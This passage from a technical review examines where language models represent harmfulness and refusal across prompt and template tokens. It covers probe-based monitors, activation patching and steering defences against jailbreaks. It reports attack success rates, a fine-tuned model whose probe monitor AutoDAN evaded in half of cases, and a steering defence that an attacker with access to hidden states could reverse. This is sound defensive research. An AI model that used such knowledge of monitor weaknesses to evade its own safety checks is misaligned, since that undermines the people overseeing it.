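| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would appear even if the reasoning had no effect, because a group of five answers tends to vary less than a group of 25. If one of the 25 answers complied by chance and the rest were refusals, the standard deviation would be 0.20 over all the answers, but only 0.08 on average over the five groups.

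Individual prompts give stronger evidence. R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced five chains of thought for a request about identity theft. It complied in every answer that followed two of them and refused in every answer that followed the other three. The hidden state at the final prompt token was the same in all five cases, so no reading of it could have predicted whether the model would comply. A monitor at that token could still have recognised the request as harmful.

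To locate the decision, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts per model where the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. If the answers varied less once a sentence was included, that sentence helped to settle the outcome.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, it fell gradually as the reasoning went on. The researchers suggest that the distilled model may have learned what deliberation looks like without fully learning to use it. They acknowledge the two models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause. The chosen prompts are also unusual, since the outcome varied much less on most prompts.

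Small differences in the first sentence could change whether the model complied. On the identity-theft request, the opening "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 answers, while an opening that described someone else asking the question led to 0.00. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Another first-person opening scored only 0.18 in the Llama model, so first-person wording alone doesn't explain the high scores.

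R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has a refusal cliff, which seems to conflict with a decision in the first sentence. Both results can hold if the first sentence largely determines the outcome and the probe detects it only at the end. The cliff would then mark where the probe starts to predict the answer well, rather than where the model changes its decision. The studies used different prompts, so this remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by measuring the refusal score after openings that nearly always lead to compliance. If the score stays high until the template tokens, it does not track the decision during the reasoning.

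### An assistant header in the middle of an answer

Template tokens can also make a harm signal easier to read. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses this in a monitor that inserts the assistant header at intervals while the model is answering. A probe reads the hidden state at one of the header's tokens. The monitor then discards the header, and the answer continues if the probe found nothing harmful.

The researchers trained the probes on 30,000 conversations. They took a reading every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each answer, which gave 600,000 examples. On held-out conversations, the header probes were more than 99.5% accurate across the model families tested, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Probes on the last token the model had written were less accurate at every layer.

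The inserted header's advantage over the last written token depends on how much of the answer has been written. The team compressed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 to two dimensions. Before the answer began, harmful and harmless examples overlapped. As the answer grew longer, the two groups separated at the inserted header but remained mixed at the last written token.

The end of the prompt may still contain information about harmful requests, despite the overlap at the start. The labels describe the answer, which the model hasn't written yet at that point, and compressing thousands of numbers to two can hide differences that a probe could use.

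The researchers also tested the header probe on prefilled harmful answers of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the longest in training. It flagged nearly all of them at every depth. With 500 harmful tokens already in place, Gemma 2 9B by itself refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four collections, while the probe flagged 99.7 to 100%.

This test may be too easy, because the probe could have learned to recognise the style of a jailbroken GPT model. Such a model wrote the prefilled answers. According to the paper's appendix, one also wrote the harmful training answers, although the main text names two public datasets as their source.

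Jailbreak tests avoid this problem because the target model writes the harmful answer itself. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on AdvBench requests, averaged over four attack methods. In the middle column, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the monitor stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The last column uses the probe.

| Model | No defence | Header, then look for a refusal | Header, then probe |
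|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The probe did well in all five models, though the Qwen result is above the 3% upper limit stated in the paper's abstract. Granite Guardian, a separate guard model from IBM, missed fewer attacks than the probe in four of the five. But in tests with Gemma, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of XSTest questions, compared with 0.4% for the probe. Because the probe reuses the model's earlier computation, it takes about 25 milliseconds to check an answer of any length, while a guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer.

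Fine-tuning can weaken the probe. After 500 steps of training on ordinary instructions, one attack method, AutoDAN, got past the Gemma probe in 50% of cases, up from 2–4%. The probe still caught nearly all prefilled answers, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the header works better than other tokens

An advantage of probing at an inserted token is that the token is always the same, while the last word of a partial answer might be "the" or "acid".

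To test whether any fixed token would work, the researchers compared several insertions in Llama 3.1 8B. A newline was much less effective than tokens from the header, such as the end-of-turn mark or the word "assistant". "Assistant" often worked best, sometimes better than the last token of the full header. A newline is just as constant as these tokens, so the header must have some other advantage.

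The researchers attribute this to safety training, in which the model repeatedly learns to refuse harmful requests right after the header. The model may therefore have learned to gather evidence of harm at the header tokens. That would fit Leong and colleagues' finding that models rely heavily on template tokens when they refuse. Ending the turn might also prompt the model to assess the text as a whole instead of predicting its next word. A question added after the prompt seems to help Anthropic's suffix probe in a similar way.

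### Two results at template tokens

The refusal cliff and header probe results seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues find that a safety signal disappears at template tokens, while *Any-Depth Alignment* finds that one becomes clearer there. Both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast.

The results probably differ because the probes learned different things. Yin and colleagues contrast refused requests with answered ones, so their score at the template tokens should fall when the model is about to comply. The header probe was trained on labels for whether the answer so far is harmful, regardless of what the model will do next. If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues argue, one can remain readable at a token where the other is weak.

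The header experiments support this explanation because they show that a model can fail to refuse after the header even when a probe there detects the harm. On Ministral, 60% of attacks produced no refusal after the header, but only 2% got past the probe. The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern with prefilled harmful answers. Checking for a refusal after the header worked less well than in other models, but the probe caught nearly everything.

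The amount of evidence also differs, because the end-of-thinking tokens come before the model has written any of its answer, while an inserted header can follow hundreds of tokens of harmful instructions. Detecting harm is probably easier at the inserted header, even if the template tokens work the same way in both cases.

A direct comparison would require training two probes on the same end-of-thinking tokens, one to detect harmful requests and the other to predict refusals. The training data would need to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the harmfulness score stayed high while the refusal score fell, the cliff would be a loss of refusal alone. If both fell, the model's representation of harm would also be weakening just before it answers, and a monitor would work better on an earlier token.

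## At which tokens does an intervention change what the model does?

Researchers test which tokens influence the answer by changing the hidden states at chosen positions, since probes can't show this. Activation patching tests the information that a state normally carries, while steering tests how the model responds to an added vector. The results can differ because a model may respond to a vector at a token where it wouldn't normally produce that vector.

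### Swapping a quarter of the prompt at a time

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used patching to compare different parts of the prompt in six Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. Their data pair harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless versions, which a language model wrote by replacing a few keywords. In one pair, a tutorial on making a bomb becomes one on making a book.

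The researchers run both prompts and store the hidden states from the harmless one. They then run the harmful prompt again, replace some of its states with the stored ones, and record the model's probabilities for the next token. The distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is the sum of their differences over every token w in the vocabulary:

‖P − Q‖ = Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if they have no token in common. The indirect effect (IE) of the replaced states M is the amount by which the swap reduces the distance to the harmless run:

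IE(M) = ‖P(harmful) − P(harmless)‖ − ‖P(patched at M) − P(harmless)‖

For example, suppose the model gives "I", "Sure" and "Here" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after the harmful prompt, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 after the harmless one. The distance is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4. If a swap changes the harmful prompt's probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the remaining distance is 0.6 and the indirect effect is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. A negative effect means that the swap moved the output further from the harmless run.

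Ganguli and Moraffah divided each prompt into four equal parts and swapped either single tokens or a whole quarter. Swapping the last quarter had the largest effect in every model, mostly in the late layers. In the early layers, the second and third quarters had small effects, below 0.05 on average, and the first quarter had none. The peak effect of swapping a single token was nearly as large as that of swapping a whole quarter. The researchers conclude that the causes of harmful output are concentrated at the end of the prompt.

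### How much of this follows from the architecture?

In the late layers, a transformer would show some concentration of intervention effects at the final token whatever the prompt was about. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final position's hidden state after the last layer, so swapping the hidden state at any other position after that layer can't change them. One layer earlier, the other positions can influence the final one only through the one remaining attention step.

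Swapping hidden states before the first word that differs does nothing, because the two runs have identical hidden states up to that point. The table shows what this limitation and the previous one imply for "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?", using the ten positions from the first section. The entries would be the same for any decoder-only transformer.

| Position swapped | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
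|---|---|---|
| 1–7, up to "a" | none | none |
| 8, "process" or "person" | the whole difference | none |
| 9, the question mark | none | none |
| 10, the closing tag | none | the whole difference |

The effect must move from position 8 to position 10 somewhere between the first layer and the last. Patching can show at which layer this happens in a particular model and whether the information passes through the question mark on the way. Comparing quarters of the prompt can't show either. If the last quarter covers positions 8 to 10, it contains every position where a swap can matter, so it must have the largest effect at every layer.

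Some of Ganguli and Moraffah's pairs have the same structure. One pair ends in "bomb" and "book", and another, about teaching children, ends in "firearms" and "computers". Other pairs differ earlier, such as one where "exploit" becomes "identify" in a request about software vulnerabilities. But the prompts in a pair generally open with the same few words, which would explain why the first quarter has no effect in the early layers. The researchers suggest that this result might help explain why attacks placed at the start of a prompt work so well, but a simpler reading of the result is that the two prompts have identical hidden states at those tokens.

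They also report a separate test in which they replace all the hidden states at one layer, and its results are hard to reconcile with the method they describe. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, nothing of the harmful prompt remains after the swap, so the model should finish exactly as in the harmless run. The indirect effect should then equal the whole original distance, whichever layer they choose. Instead, they report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero at the last layer.

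Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the negative value as a sign that the last layer acts as a gate, which the swap disrupts. But the negative value could also come from prompts of unequal length, or from a swap that replaced only part of each state. The size of the effects for each quarter is difficult to interpret without knowing what the swap replaced.

The next-token probabilities are also a weak measure of harmful behaviour. Four of the six models are base models with no chat training, so their next token may not start an answer. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the most likely next token on the bomb and book pair was "calor" before any swap and "shelter" after a swap at layer 22 or 24. Neither word begins a refusal or a tutorial, but the researchers treat the change as evidence that the swap bypassed the model's safeguards.

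A quarter of a prompt is too large a unit to distinguish the last instruction token from the template tokens. Leong and colleagues' patching experiment compared the instruction with the template directly, so it is better evidence about where the model uses the signal.

The late-layer peak in effects also isn't a reliable guide to where steering works. Ganguli and Moraffah added a vector at the three layers with the largest effects, which improved the model's defence by only about 4%. When Zhao and colleagues steered with the harmfulness direction, they got the strongest refusals in earlier layers, at layer 9 in both Llama models and layer 13 in Qwen2. A change in a late layer can easily alter the next token because it is close to the output, but few layers remain to process the new information.

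### Where a direction comes from and where it acts

A researcher who steers a model can independently choose which token to take the direction from and which tokens to apply it to. Arditi and colleagues, for example, took their refusal directions from template tokens but applied them at every position. Removing a direction everywhere made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, so the models must rely on it somewhere, but the experiment can't identify which positions matter.

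The position of a change also limits what it can affect. A vector added at one token carries through to the later layers at that token, and attention can then pass it to later tokens but never to earlier ones. In "How do I kill a process?", a vector added at the closing tag directly changes the prediction of the answer's first word, and it can affect the rest of the answer because later tokens can attend to the tag. A vector added at "kill" can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to "kill" and pick up the change. Steering every token uses all these routes at once, so it is powerful, but it doesn't show which route matters.

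### Steering only the last token

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) defend chat models against jailbreaks by changing the hidden state of only the last prompt token. They say they chose this token because it summarises the model's understanding of the prompt and shows the clearest difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

The method has three steps.

1. The researchers collect the last token's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks. At each chosen layer, they find the direction d along which these states vary most.
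2. They keep the largest entries of d, typically 5% of them, and set the rest to zero. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, about 205 remain.
3. When a new prompt arrives, they add the shortened direction to the last token's hidden state, multiplied by a strength α. A higher α makes the model more cautious.

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of harmful prompts that the defended model blocked. The number after it is the defended model's win rate against the undefended model on ordinary requests, where 50 means no loss of quality. Semantic SmoothLLM, often the strongest alternative, answers several reworded copies of the prompt and combines the results.

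| Model | No defence | Semantic SmoothLLM | Last-token steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 55.3 / 50.0 | 81.9 / 32.7 | 95.5 / 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 / 50.0 | 88.1 / 31.8 | 99.4 / 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 / 50.0 | 86.6 / 26.6 | 78.0 / 51.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.5 / 50.0 | 79.4 / 33.9 | 78.1 / 47.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.4 / 50.0 | 83.9 / 34.0 | 100.0 / 53.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7 / 50.0 | 72.3 / 30.4 | 93.9 / 52.8 |

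The table omits the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 mini, where steering raised the blocking rate from 53.2% to 79.6%. It also omits Gemma 2 2B and Qwen1.5 7B because their published results are identical to each other in nearly every column, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Steering one token was enough to make several models refuse most jailbreaks, with little loss on ordinary requests. Semantic SmoothLLM blocked more attacks than steering did on Llama 3.1 8B, and slightly more on Gemma 2 9B, but it greatly reduced response quality. However, the win rate is a poor measure of needless refusals, because ordinary requests rarely contain the alarming words found in XSTest.

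The results don't show that the last token is the best place to steer, because Shen and colleagues' ablation study varies the strength and the share of entries but keeps the position fixed. Their second reason for choosing the last token is about how well a probe could separate prompts there, not how strongly the model responds to a change. Their first reason is more relevant, since later tokens can draw on whatever the last token summarises, but those tokens can also attend directly to the rest of the prompt.

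If the last token mainly encodes refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found, the defence may work by making the model more likely to refuse without changing its judgement of the request. The defence would still protect against jailbreaks that suppress refusal, but it would also be easy to misuse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the hidden states could reverse the effect and make the model less safe.

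### Steering only the instruction

Zhao and colleagues report a small test in which they applied the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens. It was part of their reply-inversion test, where the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. They steered only the tokens before the question so that the vector would change how the model represented the request without acting directly on the words of the answer.

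This worked for the harmfulness direction, but on Qwen2 the refusal direction had almost no effect at those tokens. The clearest case is a harmful request, to which the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left the share of "No" answers close to zero, when it should have increased if the direction acted there.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may process refusal only after particular tokens, especially the template tokens. The parts of the model that act on refusal may attend to the refusal vector at the template tokens but not at ordinary words. That would fit the finding that refusals dropped when the team deleted the template tokens, and the finding that inserting header tokens in the middle of an answer can trigger a refusal.

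The refusal direction may also have been too weak at the instruction tokens. The team added each direction at its original length, without scaling it to the hidden states. If those states are longer at instruction tokens than at the final prompt token, the refusal direction would change them proportionally less. Repeating the test with the direction scaled up would show whether its position or its strength explains the result.

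The result may also be specific to this task or to Qwen2. In the paper's ordinary steering test, the refusal direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. The paper says this test added the harmfulness direction to all tokens of the instruction, but doesn't repeat this for the refusal direction. If both were added to the same tokens, the refusal direction can work when added to the instruction in at least one setting.

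The experiment also doesn't test the harmfulness direction on the template tokens alone. If it had no effect there, each direction would work only in the part of the prompt where the team found it, which would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the two signals at different tokens. If the harmfulness direction worked in both places, the instruction tokens would be one of several places where the model can take in a signal of harm.

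### Equal factors are not equal doses

Comparing locations requires a fair way to set the strength at each one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B towards 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, such as the syntax of C and C++. They took each steering vector v from the last prompt token and added it to the hidden states h after multiplying it by a factor λ:

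h′ = h + λv

They did this at four sets of tokens. For each set, they found the smallest factor at which most outputs began to break down into nonsense or heavy repetition, and used that factor as the maximum.

| Tokens steered | Largest factor, Gemma 2B | Largest factor, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

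When only the last prompt token was steered, the models' outputs broke down at a factor 10 to 16 times as large as when every prompt token was steered. The factors measure when outputs break down. Steering the last token might produce the concept just as often before that point, so the ratio doesn't show that it is 10 to 16 times less effective.

Adding up the changes across tokens doesn't make the interventions comparable either. In a 40-token prompt, a factor of 5 at every token adds 200 copies of the vector, while a factor of 50 at the last token adds 50. By this count, steering the whole prompt is four times as strong. But the models wrote up to 32 tokens, so a factor of 50 at every output token could add up to 1,600 copies, and Gemma's limit for output tokens was the same as for the last prompt token alone.

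The effect of adding a steering vector at a single token also depends on the length of that token's hidden state. Suppose the state has a length of 100 and the steering vector has a length of 10 and is at a right angle to it. If we multiply the vector by 5 before adding it, the original state still accounts for 80% of the squared length of the result. If we multiply it by 50, the original state accounts for about 4%. Each later layer rescales the state before using it, so with a factor of 50 these layers would receive little besides the steering vector.

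A model can perhaps still work when this happens only at the last prompt token, because the rest of the prompt is intact and later tokens can attend to it. When every prompt token changes, no intact copy of the request remains. This would explain why the limit is lower when steering the whole prompt, although Gao and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

The same factor can also steer some prompts more strongly than others. For each test prompt, the researchers compared the model's state on the original prompt with its state when an instruction asked for the concept. The difference gave them a direction specific to that prompt. They then split the general steering vector into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. Shrinking the perpendicular part made the outputs more stable, but the concept appeared only at higher factors. They present results on this trade-off for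 all four sets of tokens.

Prompts with similar differences did not respond similarly to steering. For Gemma, there was a correlation of −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, between how similar two prompts' differences were and how far apart the steering factors were at which the concept appeared. We can therefore estimate a location's average effect over many prompts, but a few examples could easily be misleading.

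These experiments did not involve harm or refusal. A model can mention C syntax anywhere in an answer, but it usually refuses in the first few words, so the last prompt token may matter more for refusal than for the concepts tested here. Still, the limits in the table suggest that using the same factor at every location would mean comparing a weak intervention at one location with a destructive one at another.

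Sadeghi and Becker control the dose more carefully. They multiply the steering vector by the length of the hidden state it changes, so a strength of 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as that state. They then measure the side effect of steering on neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(next-token probabilities without steering ‖ next-token probabilities with steering)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if steering leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and grows as the probabilities with and without steering become more different. Comparing two directions at the same KL prevents one from seeming more effective just because it disturbs the model more. Adjusting for the length of the hidden states was not enough by itself. The researchers set the permitted side effect using a strength of 0.1 for Llama and Qwen but only 0.01 for Gemma, whose hidden states are far longer.

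The same method could compare token positions. A researcher would choose a separate factor for the instruction tokens, the template tokens and the last token, so that all three had the same K. Sadeghi and Becker caution that interventions with equal effects on neutral text may not disrupt the task equally, so the researcher would also need to count corrupted answers.

### Does a good probe direction also steer well?

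In the three models from their pooling study, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction for truth and sentiment was not the best steering direction. Designers often assume that the same direction is best for both detecting and changing a property, so they reuse a probe's direction as a steering vector.

A direction that detects a property well may not be the best one for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the property plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along that direction with a vector of length 1 raises the first number by only 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount, although the second carries no information about the property. The difference in means is (1, 0), and steering along it with a vector of the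 same length raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

To move gradually from one kind of direction to the other, the researchers use the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The parameter λ controls how much the direction accounts for the variation within classes, and is not a steering strength. When λ is small, the direction accounts for this variation fully, as the probe in the example does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference in means.

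The team steered from the last prompt token onward. In all six combinations of model and property, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than the directions that worked best for probing. When the team repeated the test at ten layers, this held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, property and layer.

At the same side effect, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means for truth, but 99–111% for sentiment. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% better than the difference in means, but this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when probing and steering used the same texts.

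An experiment on a third property shows why a random direction is a useful control. The researchers steered the models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to factual questions. On questions where a model had been wrong and inconsistent, the share of "don't know" replies rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random vector with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Some answers were evidently so unstable that steering in almost any direction could change them. The same might be true of responses to borderline requests, so without a random control, a rise in refusals after steering is only partial evidence that the chosen direction matters.

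For this property, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama, so the gap between detecting and steering does not always appear. Sadeghi and Becker did not test harmfulness or refusal. They advise checking how well a probe's direction steers before reusing it.

Most of the harm-related steering described so far avoids the problem, because Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both steer with differences in means. The risk is greater for a detector such as HERALD (Mohammad and Bayazıt's last-token monitor), whose directions adjust for variation within each class. Those directions may work well for recognising harmful prompts but poorly for making a model refuse them.
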